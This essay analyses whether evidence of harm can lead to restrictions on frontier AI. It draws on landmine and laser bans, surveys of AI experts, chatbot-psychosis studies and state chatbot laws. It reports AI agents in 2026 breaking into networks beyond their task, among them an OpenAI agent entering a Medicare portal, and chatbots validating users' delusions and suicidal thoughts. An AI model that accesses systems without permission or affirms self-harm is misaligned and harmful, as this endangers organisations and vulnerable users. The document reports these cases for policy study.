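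The M85 trials gave governments a reason to keep a weapon, whereas the AI evaluations gave companies a reason to hold back. The AI conclusions are somewhat more reliable because a model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can do at least that much, while good behavior in a test doesn't show how a model will behave elsewhere. A law that exempted models that had passed their developer's safety tests would therefore have the same problem as the M85 trials. Anthropic's own audits gave no warning of its models' break-ins. Developers' figures would also be harder to check. Clearance teams could check the M85 manufacturer's figure by counting unexploded bomblets in an olive grove, but anyone checking an AI developer's figure would need access to its logs.

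## Does frontier AI meet the conditions under which physicians' evidence worked?

Political scientists have proposed several explanations for why some campaigns change what governments do and others don't. Four of them can be applied to the weapons cases and then to frontier AI.

### What campaigns seem to need

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied international campaigns on subjects from slavery to rainforests. They found that campaigners did best when they could point to bodily harm to vulnerable people and tell a short causal story about who was responsible. The case of a farmer who has lost a foot to a landmine meets both conditions.

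In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), Richard Price attributed the landmine ban to the stigma that networks of campaigners built around the weapon. He noticed that the campaigners "grafted" the new taboo onto older ones, much as the ICRC did when it put gassed soldiers on the cover of its brochure about lasers.

In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), Peter Haas argued that officials who face a technical problem they don't understand turn to specialists, and that specialists have the most influence when they agree on what causes the problem and what to do about it.

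Scharre and Lamberth emphasise that weapons are easier to restrict when they have low military value and there is a clear line that each side can check. They add that an agreement is easier to reach when fewer countries have to join. They also cite Sean Watts's observation that weapons are hard to restrict if military hospitals already know how to treat the wounds.

Most of this theory comes from campaigns that succeeded, which is a problem because failed campaigns may also have had sympathetic victims and united experts. Scharre and Lamberth also examined failures, so their conditions deserve more weight.

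| Condition | Antipersonnel mines | Blinding lasers | Atmospheric nuclear tests | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bodily harm to identifiable people, short causal chain | Yes | Yes, mostly from accidents | No, the cancers were a statistical estimate | Yes in 1945, otherwise from models | Rarely so far |
| Stigma and a network of advocates | Yes | Yes, partly borrowed from gas | Partly | Yes, but weak in nuclear-armed states | A broad network, little stigma |
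| Experts agree | On the wounds | On the injury | No, they disputed the cancer risk | On the effects, not on deterrence | On past incidents more than on future danger |
| Low value to those giving it up | Fairly low for most members | Low | Low, since tests could continue underground | No | No |
| Clear, checkable line | Clear, but no routine inspections | Fairly clear, but no measurement can check it | Yes | Clear, but states can hide warheads | Not yet |
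| Result | Ban without several major powers | Ban | Ban by three powers | Ban that no nuclear-armed state has joined | Mostly companies' own limits |

Some of these entries fit the theories badly. Three governments stopped testing in the atmosphere although the resulting cancers were known only from a disputed estimate. Rifle bullets have obvious victims and injure them directly, yet states never adopted a protocol on them. So identifiable victims and expert agreement may help, but neither is necessary or sufficient. Low value fits the cases best, since in all three successful ones most of the states that signed gave up something they could manage without.

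### Victims, blame and stigma

The victims of the 2026 AI break-ins were mostly organisations. In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. According to Armitage and his two co-founders of Physicians for AI Safety, OpenAI discovered this in August and told the responsible agency on 10 September by emailing a public inbox. The causal chain was short, but officials believe the agent accessed no personal information, so campaigners had no injured patient to talk about. The three physicians warn that the same behaviour in a prescribing system or a patient monitor would put patients at direct risk. They're right, and a single such death could quickly change this entry in the table.

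Keck and Sikkink's condition also requires somebody to blame. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes official definitions of AI for increasingly leaving out the people who build it. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel defined AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives.

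This probably made little difference in the Hugging Face case, where everyone knew which company had trained the model and turned off its safeguards. It could matter more when an agent does something nobody asked for. The developer, the customer and the owner of a badly secured server could then all blame each other. A definition that doesn't mention people would not help a court or a parliament decide which of them to hold responsible.

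The network that Price's theory requires already exists. Groups that agree on little else have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which favours keeping people in charge of AI. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the campaign group Pause AI.

Stigma is much harder to find, even among doctors. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 81% said they used AI professionally, more than double the 2023 share (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). It is difficult to make people abhor something they use at work. Campaigners could still stigmatize particular uses. Most governments already condemn biological weapons, for example, so they would readily condemn an AI system that helped to make one. But the stigma would apply only to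 that use, so a developer could block the use and keep selling the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

### Do AI experts agree?

The companies and METR broadly agree on what happened in this year's break-ins. Researchers disagree much more about what could happen next.

The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. They questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023, about 15% of those they had invited. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. But 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. A researcher can consistently hold both views, so both sides can quote the survey.

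Researchers who worry a lot about AI may have been more or less likely than others to reply. The researchers also answered before AI agents attacked real companies, so their answers are a poor guide to opinion at the end of 2026.

Severin Field's smaller survey of 111 experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), suggests that some of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", a basic argument for expecting trouble. It holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to want the same means to them, such as money, computing power and not being switched off. Researchers who have never met this argument differ from doctors who have studied the same X-ray and read it differently.

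Other experts know the arguments but reject probability estimates altogether. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think it is "not meaningful" to put a probability on the risk from human-level AI because there is no past data to calibrate it.

Haas also requires experts to agree on a remedy, but respondents to the 2023 survey disagreed about whether AI progress should be faster or slower. They broadly supported more research on reducing risks, so a government that asked for their advice would find clear support for funding that research but not for restricting AI.

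Governments limited nuclear tests despite a similar disagreement, but they gave up fairly little by doing so. Few people would accept doubt about harm as a reason to give up something they valued highly.

### Who would pay for a restriction?

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, compares chemical and nuclear weapons to show how a weapon's value affects whether states give it up. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, but states have largely renounced chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because nuclear weapons are so politically useful. The paper likens AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which have many uses besides military ones.

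Frontier AI is valuable to far more people than any of the weapons were. A ban on mines took a weapon away from armies, but the farmers it protected gave up nothing, and neither did farmers in countries without mines. A limit on frontier AI would also affect programmers, small businesses and patients, most of whom have not been harmed by AI and would lose something they like.

Newton (2026) makes this case for medicine in *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*, arguing that AI already helps physicians treat patients and that speculation about what might happen is no reason to wait. In September, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla went further in *JAMA*. They concluded that AI working alone is likely to do better at the thinking parts of medicine than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI. If they are right, every month of delay leads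 to avoidable deaths. But the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, pointed out that some of the studies they relied on were simulations. Khosla's firm was also an early investor in OpenAI.

Newton's argument is strongest against a restriction that takes away tools doctors already use. A pause in training larger models would leave those tools in place and delay only their successors. The patients whom a delayed model would have saved are as hard to identify as the people whom a restriction would protect. The patients have a political advantage, though, because the companies that would lose money from a pause are easy to identify and have a financial reason to speak on the patients' behalf.

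The test ban suggests a way around this, since it left governments a substitute for what they gave up. Safeguards that block a narrow class of weapons information do something similar for AI, because nearly all customers can still use the model much as before. But the substitute has to remove the danger, and blocking a few subjects will not do that if the danger from frontier AI lies in a model's general tendency to ignore limits.

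Lamberth and Scharre observe that it may be easier to ban weapons that armed forces don't yet rely on, as happened with blinding lasers. That opportunity is shrinking for AI. According to Fujimoto and Benz's *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies to build military applications on frontier models.

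### Where could anyone draw the line?

A ban on all AI would be unworkable. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to nineteenth-century states agreeing on "No industrialization". Any workable rule has to single out some systems or uses, and a badly chosen description of them leaves gaps. Before the First World War, states outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles, so Germany's release of chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 was technically allowed.

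The nuclear powers could check complicated rules because they could measure physical things. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, give the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical from the outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can detect a harmful tendency in an AI model. Researchers are trying to infer a model's intentions from its internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet produce conclusive evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept.

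A ban can hold without verification, as the one on blinding lasers has, but few armies had much reason to break that ban. When a technology is very valuable, a government will want proof that its rivals have given it up too. That proof is hard to get because inspectors who can see enough to confirm compliance may also discover secrets worth stealing. AI companies would have the same worry about outsiders reading their code.

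Computing hardware is the best candidate for a physical check because inspectors can count chips, and Lamberth and Scharre include limits on it among their options. But a chip count measures how much computing power a developer has, and evidence of harm is little help in deciding where to set the limit, because two models trained on the same number of chips may behave very differently.

Frontier AI has only a few developers, nearly all in the United States and China, so an agreement to restrict it would need fewer parties than one on military AI in general. Lamberth and Scharre think military AI will be hard to control because so many countries will have it. A frontier agreement would have to come quickly or be updated often, because the frontier keeps moving.

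Even a few parties need a reason to trust each other. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between 1900 and 1991 and found that armies kept to the laws of war mainly when their enemies did. "Unilateral restraint is rare," he concluded. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were unilateral, so it's not surprising that they lasted weeks rather than years.

### Can people who build AI be believed about it?

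The ICRC's surgeons treated people injured by mines and earned nothing from mine sales. Some doctors were less independent of the weapons industry or the military, such as the army surgeon who helped to test the dumdum bullet. Most of the leading experts on frontier models work, or used to work, for the companies that make them, and many own shares in those companies. Campaigners on AI therefore often have to explain their main witnesses' ties to the industry, which campaigners against mines never had to do.

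University researchers have ties to industry too. Casper and his co-authors cite a 2020 study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, which found that a large majority of computer science professors at four leading North American universities had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money or an award from one. The data is old and treats a small prize the same as ten years of salary, so it doesn't measure how much any professor depends on a company now. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were also among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

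One would expect this money to make researchers play down the dangers of AI, as tobacco companies' money did with smoking. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 article in which seventeen researchers argued that governments should demand strong evidence before committing to far-reaching AI rules. Five of them, including a vice-president at Meta and several company founders, had industry positions that the article did not disclose. A note added later said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't name the companies. The argument may still be right, but industry ties give more reason to doubt researchers who play down the dangers than those who warn of them.

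Salvaggio disagrees. He thinks warnings of human extinction work as free advertising because they make the latest product sound powerful. They also draw attention to what the system might do and away from the people who decided to build it that way.

Both views can be right about different speakers. A warning goes against the speaker's interest only if the speaker loses something by giving it, or would lose something if people acted on it. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic over concern that AI could cause human extinction. He gave up a job at one of the world's leading AI companies to say so. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown in the following days. They gave up much less than Coxon did, because a chief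 executive who asks for a slowdown loses nothing until one happens, and may lose little even then if it also binds competitors.

The executives may still be sincere. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, takes a sensible position in *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Greer believes the executives when they say the technology is dangerous but does not trust them to regulate it.

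Documents are often more convincing than opinions. OpenAI's published list of the warnings it missed before the Hugging Face attack is credible because California can use it against the company in court. Insiders also had to supply the evidence, since METR's investigators could read the transcripts only with OpenAI's permission. Ignoring everyone with industry ties would exclude most of the people who have seen how these systems behave.

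The closest precedent for AI researchers may be the physicists who built the atomic bomb. Some of them founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 to warn the public about the bomb, and having built it gave them authority. But they had worked for a government at war and held no shares in what they built.

### Doctors' campaigns on AI

Doctors could supply the independence that AI researchers lack, and a few have been trying to since at least 2019. In March of that year, 276 people signed a letter from the "global health community" calling for an international ban on autonomous weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2019). The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, hosted the letter and verified the signatures. It has since collected many more signatures, over 134,000, for a statement against developing superintelligence (AI far more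 capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely.

Twelve days after the letter, the *BMJ* published *Lethal autonomous weapons* (2019) by Emilia Javorsky, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Ira Helfand of IPPNW. Javorsky was also the contact for the letter. The three complained that the medical community had been "conspicuously absent" from the debate on these weapons.

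Doctors' warnings then widened from weapons to AI in general. The doctors who compared AI with nuclear weapons in 2023 also wanted a moratorium on research into self-improving general-purpose AI until governments regulated it properly, according to BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*. No moratorium followed, and Armitage (2025) later wrote in *Artificial general intelligence* that health professionals had paid almost no attention to the threat from human-level AI.

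In September 2026 Armitage, a British GP, founded Physicians for AI Safety with Esha Khurana, a psychiatrist in Pittsburgh, and Erik Jentzen, a German physician working in Basel. They ask doctors and medical students to sign a one-sentence statement calling the prevention of severe harm from AI "a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war". It closely resembles a statement from three years earlier about "the risk of extinction from AI", whose signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The physicians replaced extinction with severe harm, which is easier for a cautious doctor to accept.

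It is unclear how many have accepted it. The founders' article introducing the campaign, published on 29 October, doesn't give the number of signatures. Armitage names one signatory, Helfand, in an email asking another doctor to sign, which the website Blog for Iowa reproduced. Helfand had helped to write the *BMJ* article seven years earlier, so his support doesn't show that the campaign has reached new people.

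Blog for Iowa also reported that six prominent physician organisations had joined the statement. This seems to be a mix-up with another statement on a different subject. The American College of Physicians' *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026), dated 1 October, lists six associations: the College, the AMA, and the national bodies for family doctors, paediatricians, obstetricians and surgeons. Littrell, who dates the statement to 30 September, reports that it came a day after the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". The associations replied that such claims diminish physicians' expertise and could undermine patients' trust, but also said that AI had "tremendous potential". They were defending the doctor's role in the clinic, which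 does not require a limit on frontier AI.

Nor does the sentence from Physicians for AI Safety. The founders kept it short so that people could sign without endorsing any forecast or policy. They themselves oppose deploying advanced AI systems that lack proven safeguards. Blocking such deployment would be a serious restriction, but signing the sentence doesn't count as supporting it.

IPPNW, the obvious ally, gives priority to nuclear disarmament and treats AI as another argument for it. In its newsletter, *Vital Signs* (2026), Ruth Mitchell says that AI makes nuclear war more likely and that armed forces can't reverse AI's integration into nuclear weapons systems. She concludes that "we must eliminate nuclear weapons".

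### What does clinical expertise add?

In 2019, Javorsky, Tegmark and Helfand argued that doctors have moral authority and credibility on what war does to human health. They also argued that doctors understand the risks of automated decisions, because they know how often a case depends on ambiguous or missing data. They asked how an algorithm could replace human judgement in killing people if none can replace a doctor's judgement in treating patients.

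This was a good argument in 2019, but it depends on doctors being better than machines. Anyone who accepts Emanuel and Khosla's conclusion could ask why a machine that diagnoses better should not also choose targets better. The objection to letting machines kill has to have another basis, such as who is responsible for a death, and doctors have no special authority on that.

Doctors also have a professional stake in AI that they never had in landmines, because AI could compete with them for work. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA issued a framework in August insisting that physicians remain central to care. Sceptics may now suspect that doctors who warn about AI are protecting their own work, and the six associations' statement has probably added to that suspicion.

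Clinical knowledge is most useful when it shows that treatment would fail, as it did for blinding lasers and nuclear war. Armitage and his co-founders make the same kind of argument about AI, warning that it could help someone produce a pathogen that resists every existing medical countermeasure. Infectious disease specialists can judge what such a pathogen would do and how long a vaccine would take to develop, but they need the AI researchers' tests to judge how much a particular model would help someone make one.

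Public health experts can also compare very different threats in one unit. A commission convened by *The Lancet* estimated how many years of healthy life the world could save by dealing with various threats before 2100 (Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*). Obesity ranked highest, at 23.1 billion years, equivalent to about 46 Covid-19 pandemics. The commission treated nuclear war and malicious uses of AI, including new bioweapons, as special cases, rating both as having "extinction potential" despite a low probability.

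That is an impressive endorsement of the concern, but it is weaker evidence than the figure for obesity. Doctors have measured obesity's effects in millions of patients, but they have never seen a patient with an AI-designed disease. The commission left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, because nobody has made any and it was too early to quantify the danger. It's debatable whether the danger of an AI-designed plague is any easier to quantify.

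Doctors could supply evidence from patients, which AI researchers mostly can't. Armitage and his colleagues list dependency, self-harm and reinforced harmful beliefs among the risks to the millions of people who turn to AI for companionship or advice. A psychiatrist who suspects that a chatbot has made someone's illness worse can take a history, record what the person was like before, and compare cases with other clinics. The ICRC's surgeons began in much the same way, with a form for each patient.

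## Can evidence restrict harms spread thinly over many people?

A diffuse harm is damage spread over many people that is visible in statistics but hard to prove in any single case. Cancer from nuclear fallout was an early example, and delusions would be another if chatbots make them slightly more common. A psychiatrist can't be sure that a chatbot caused a patient's delusions, because people had delusions long before chatbots existed. Injuries from buried mines are easier to attribute, since a surgeon can recognise a wound that hardly anything else causes.

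To show that AI causes part of a common harm, researchers need to know the background rate, which is how often the harm would happen without AI. They also have to account for confounding, in which something else, such as loneliness, makes people more likely both to use a chatbot and to fall ill. Researchers usually do this by comparing users with similar people who don't use AI, but these people become harder to find as AI spreads. The records are also split between AI companies, which know who used a chatbot and for how long, and hospitals and governments, which know who fell ill or died.

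### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a harm kills 10 in every 100,000 people a year, close to the world's suicide rate, and using AI raises the death rate by a hypothetical 1%. Among a billion users, 100,000 would die each year without AI, and another 1,000 would die because of it.

To detect the increase, researchers could compare users with an equally large group of non-users. A standard formula gives the size of each group in person-years, where one person-year is one person followed for a year:

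person-years per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₀ + r₁) ÷ (r₁ − r₀)²

Here r₀ is the yearly death rate among non-users (0.0001) and r₁ is the rate among users (0.000101). The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to the usual 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real increase. This gives:

7.84 × 0.000201 ÷ 0.000001² ≈ 1.6 billion

Each group would contain about 160,000 deaths. Researchers would have to follow a billion users for more than a year and a half, along with a billion similar people who never touched AI. Larger effects are far easier to detect:

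| Increase caused by AI | Extra deaths a year among a billion users | Person-years needed in each group | Deaths among the study's non-users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1.6 billion | 160,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 16 million | 1,600 |
| 100% | 100,000 | 240,000 | 24 |

Researchers need the non-users for comparison because nobody can predict a suicide rate to within 1%, and national rates often change by more than that from one year to the next. If researchers already knew the background rate, an extra 1,000 deaths would stand out, because chance alone would typically move the total by only about 300 from the expected 100,000.

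Confounding is a worse problem than size. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people. Men made up 61.5% of those who used AI every day and 48.5% of everyone else. American men die by suicide roughly four times as often as women, so this difference would make the suicide rate of daily users about 16% higher than that of everyone else even if AI were harmless. Researchers can correct for sex, but they usually don't know who has recently divorced or is showing the first signs of paranoia. An error of 1% from such unmeasured differences would be as large as the whole effect.

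Daily AI users in the survey had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression, after adjustment for age, sex, income and other factors, but this does not show that AI use harmed them. Perlis and colleagues write that AI use may cause depression, depression may lead people to use AI, or neither may be true. *Beyond Frequency* found no link between overall AI use and depressive symptoms among Chinese university students after adjustment. Students who used AI for companionship had slightly more symptoms and those who used it to look things up had slightly fewer, so an average over all users can hide harm to some.

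### What psychiatrists have recorded

Confounding also affects single cases. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a British emergency department with delusions of grandeur, hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had found thousands of chatbot messages from the previous three months, including replies suggesting she had supernatural powers. But she had a fever and had gone a week without sleep. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports on a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. As the title indicates, Shah and Morrin attributed his psychosis mainly to substance use, not to the chatbot.

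Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at an American medical centre. They judged that a chatbot had worsened psychosis in 28 of them, or 0.013%. It had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28, and seemed to have set off new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, a larger share than among patients who used AI harmlessly. This suggests that people in the early stages of the illness may be especially vulnerable, though the harmless group had only 17 patients. The 28 were included because a clinician had noted that a chatbot made things worse, so the comparison can't test whether that judgement was right.

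A Danish team screened nearly 54,000 patient records and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, according to PsyPost. Fortune (2026) reports that the team also found 32 cases in which chatbots relieved loneliness. Records of potential harm became more frequent over time, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. This could mean that chatbots were doing more damage, more patients were using them, or doctors had started asking about them after reading the news. Both hospital counts are probably too low, since they include only cases where someone asked about chatbot use and wrote down the answer.

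*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 accounts from people who said a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. Four describe suicides. The accounts show what such harm can look like, but they can't show how common it is, because people chose whether to report it.

### What OpenAI can count

ChatGPT has far more users than any hospital has patients. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for California's legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, puts the first group at roughly 560,000 people. That implies 800 million weekly users, so the second group would be about 1.2 million.

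These figures do not measure how many people in distress ChatGPT harmed, helped or did not affect. People in distress use it for the same reasons as everyone else, and some use it because they are in distress.

These figures may also be wrong. OpenAI explains that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.01% of users are psychotic or manic, and the software catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.06% of everybody else. It would then flag 0.07% of users, and six out of seven flags would be mistakes. Bergson and colleagues write that their own figure of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimate, but this overstates the agreement. OpenAI's estimate is about five times higher, and it is a share of all users in one week, while theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years.

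A useful study would combine OpenAI's records of how long each user chats with psychiatrists' records of who ends up in hospital, since neither group generally has access to the other's. Researchers also have limited access to data from companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) gives this as the reason there are few studies of the apps' users.

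### What trials can and can't detect

A randomised trial addresses confounding by assigning people to chatbots at random. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials with 3,534 British adults in total. In the longer one, 2,028 people talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal workings to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking.

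At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to four points. But users of the warmer versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this grew over the month. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to mental or social health. This is good evidence that a chatbot's design can make people more attached to it without making them better off.

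But researchers can learn almost nothing about deaths from it. The longer trial covered about 156 person-years, so at a rate of 10 deaths per 100,000 people a year, they would expect 0.016 deaths. They would need to run the trial more than 60 times to expect one death.

Other trials have more basic gaps. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people who used a chatbot for longer each day became more dependent on it, but the study had no group without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included one, but for only three weeks.

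*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) examined 119 articles and identified no randomised trials of harm, which researchers often can't run ethically. Of the seven articles on AI psychosis, six were purely conceptual. In one study that followed people over time, poor mental health predicted later problematic chatbot use, but not the reverse. *The Parallel Consultation*, another 2026 review, concludes that current evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

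### Did deaths or data move legislators?

Legislators did not wait for that proof.

| Law | Signed | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 243 | 13 October 2025 | Operators need a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts; known minors get a reminder to take a break at least every three hours |
| California SB 1119 | 10 September 2026 | Time limits for minors, alerts to parents about threats of self-harm, safety plans |
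| New York S9051B | 28 October 2026, in force from January 2027 | Bans a dozen features for under-18s, including claims to be a real person, flattery and encouraging secrecy |

California's *SB 243* (2025) was the first companion chatbot law with protections tailored to minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Twelve states had regulated companion chatbots by mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), although it names only eleven. Because California's definition of a companion chatbot can include general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, these laws are the clearest binding restrictions on frontier AI to have followed documented harm. That year's break-ins by AI agents were far better documented but had led to no binding restrictions by December.

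Individual deaths seem to have mattered more than population data. California named its 2026 chatbot law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawsuit alleges that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed for legislators eight cases of violence or self-harm that people had blamed on a chatbot, and reprinted part of Raine's last exchange with ChatGPT. The population figures it cited, including OpenAI's, showed how many people might be at risk rather than how many a chatbot had harmed. The committee also acknowledged that experts stop short of claiming that chatbots cause psychosis. In June 2026 Annalena Baerbock, the president of the UN General Assembly, mentioned reports of teenagers "being encouraged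 towards suicide" when she introduced the UN's AI panel, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

Chat logs help explain why these cases were persuasive. A log can show exactly what a product did, as a fragment in a wound can show which weapon caused it. It can't show that the person would otherwise have lived, but a legislature can prohibit a product from encouraging a child to keep suicidal thoughts secret without settling that question or knowing any death rate.

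The cases alone weren't enough to secure every restriction. In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or sexual conversations. According to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, OpenAI supported the law he signed a year later. That law probably affects the company fairly little, since the June version of the bill set a default limit of two hours a day and OpenAI says teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT.

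State governments are also using older laws. On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it hurt children and deceived adults, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT. The states are suing under consumer protection law, so they can focus on how the company treated its customers and probably won't have to prove that ChatGPT raised the suicide rate.

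Evidence of harms spread over many people has led to restrictions before. In August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to settle claims from nearly every state. The science on social media was far from conclusive. Perlis and colleagues note that nobody has established that social media causes depression, and that in two trials people who gave it up for a while improved only very slightly.

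### Grok's images

A harm can affect many people and still be easy to trace in each case. In late December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, began asking its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results in public. Each image showed which product had made it, and often who the victim was, so no one needed a background rate or a comparison group to show that Grok had caused the harm.

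Restrictions followed within two weeks. On 9 January 2026 X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia the day after. X then announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Both countries had lifted their blocks by early February, after the company promised safeguards.

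The best-known count came after these decisions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated on 22 January that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Because the images were public, the group could extrapolate from a sample of 20,000. The harm was visible, and governments also had a legal test to apply, since many countries had already outlawed sexual images of children and some had outlawed intimate images made without consent.

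If the same chatbot had instead made a million lonely people slightly lonelier, it might have done more damage in total, but no screenshot could have shown the harm.

### Restrictions in schools

School systems have restricted AI with even less evidence of harm. In September 2026 New York City announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (September 2026). The two cities have the largest school districts in the United States.

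Two months later, Stanford researchers reported that only 52 of 1,686 papers on AI in education, or 3%, could test cause and effect. According to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (November 2026), students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. That is a reason to treat AI tutors differently from AI that writes students' essays, which a ban on all student use can't do.

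The districts may still be right. Among the harms they reviewed, Diel and colleagues found the best evidence that people perform worse after handing mental work to a chatbot, though the experiments cover few kinds of task. A city might sensibly keep AI away from young children until it knows more.

But a blanket ban is a poor way to learn more, because it removes the comparison group. Schools are an unusually good place to study a diffuse harm, because every pupil has a test score and researchers don't have to wait for a rare event. By the usual formula, detecting a very small difference, a twentieth of a standard deviation, takes about 6,300 pupils in each group. The true number would be several times higher, because pupils at the same school resemble each other, but New York has hundreds of thousands of pupils. If it had introduced its ban in half its schools first, chosen by lottery, it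 could have measured the effect within a year.

### Better data or better targets?

One conclusion is that governments should make companies share data and then pay for the epidemiology. California has started to do this. From July 2027, chatbot operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The June version of the 2026 bill would also have given researchers access to anonymised, aggregated data from safety audits. These data might show whether warnings about self-harm became more common. But nobody could link them to individual health records, so they would not show whether heavy users fared worse than otherwise similar people.

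Linked records would need strong privacy protections and would still miss small effects. With ten million users and ten million comparable non-users, a year of death records could reveal an increase of about 13% at the rates in the example above, but would almost certainly miss an increase of 1%. Ruling out a large increase would still be useful, because it would show legislators that drastic restrictions could save few lives. Companies could also introduce new safeguards for randomly chosen users first and let outside researchers compare the results.

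The other conclusion is that laws based on vivid cases may target the wrong harms. California and New York wrote their strictest rules for minors, but the median age was 27.5 among Bergson and colleagues' 28 patients and 35 in the 185 reported cases. In the American depression survey, depression was clearly linked with daily AI use among people aged 25 to 64, but not among 18- to 24-year-olds. These findings suggest that many of the people at risk are adults whom the strictest rules don't cover, though they don't prove that children are safer, since the survey excluded them.

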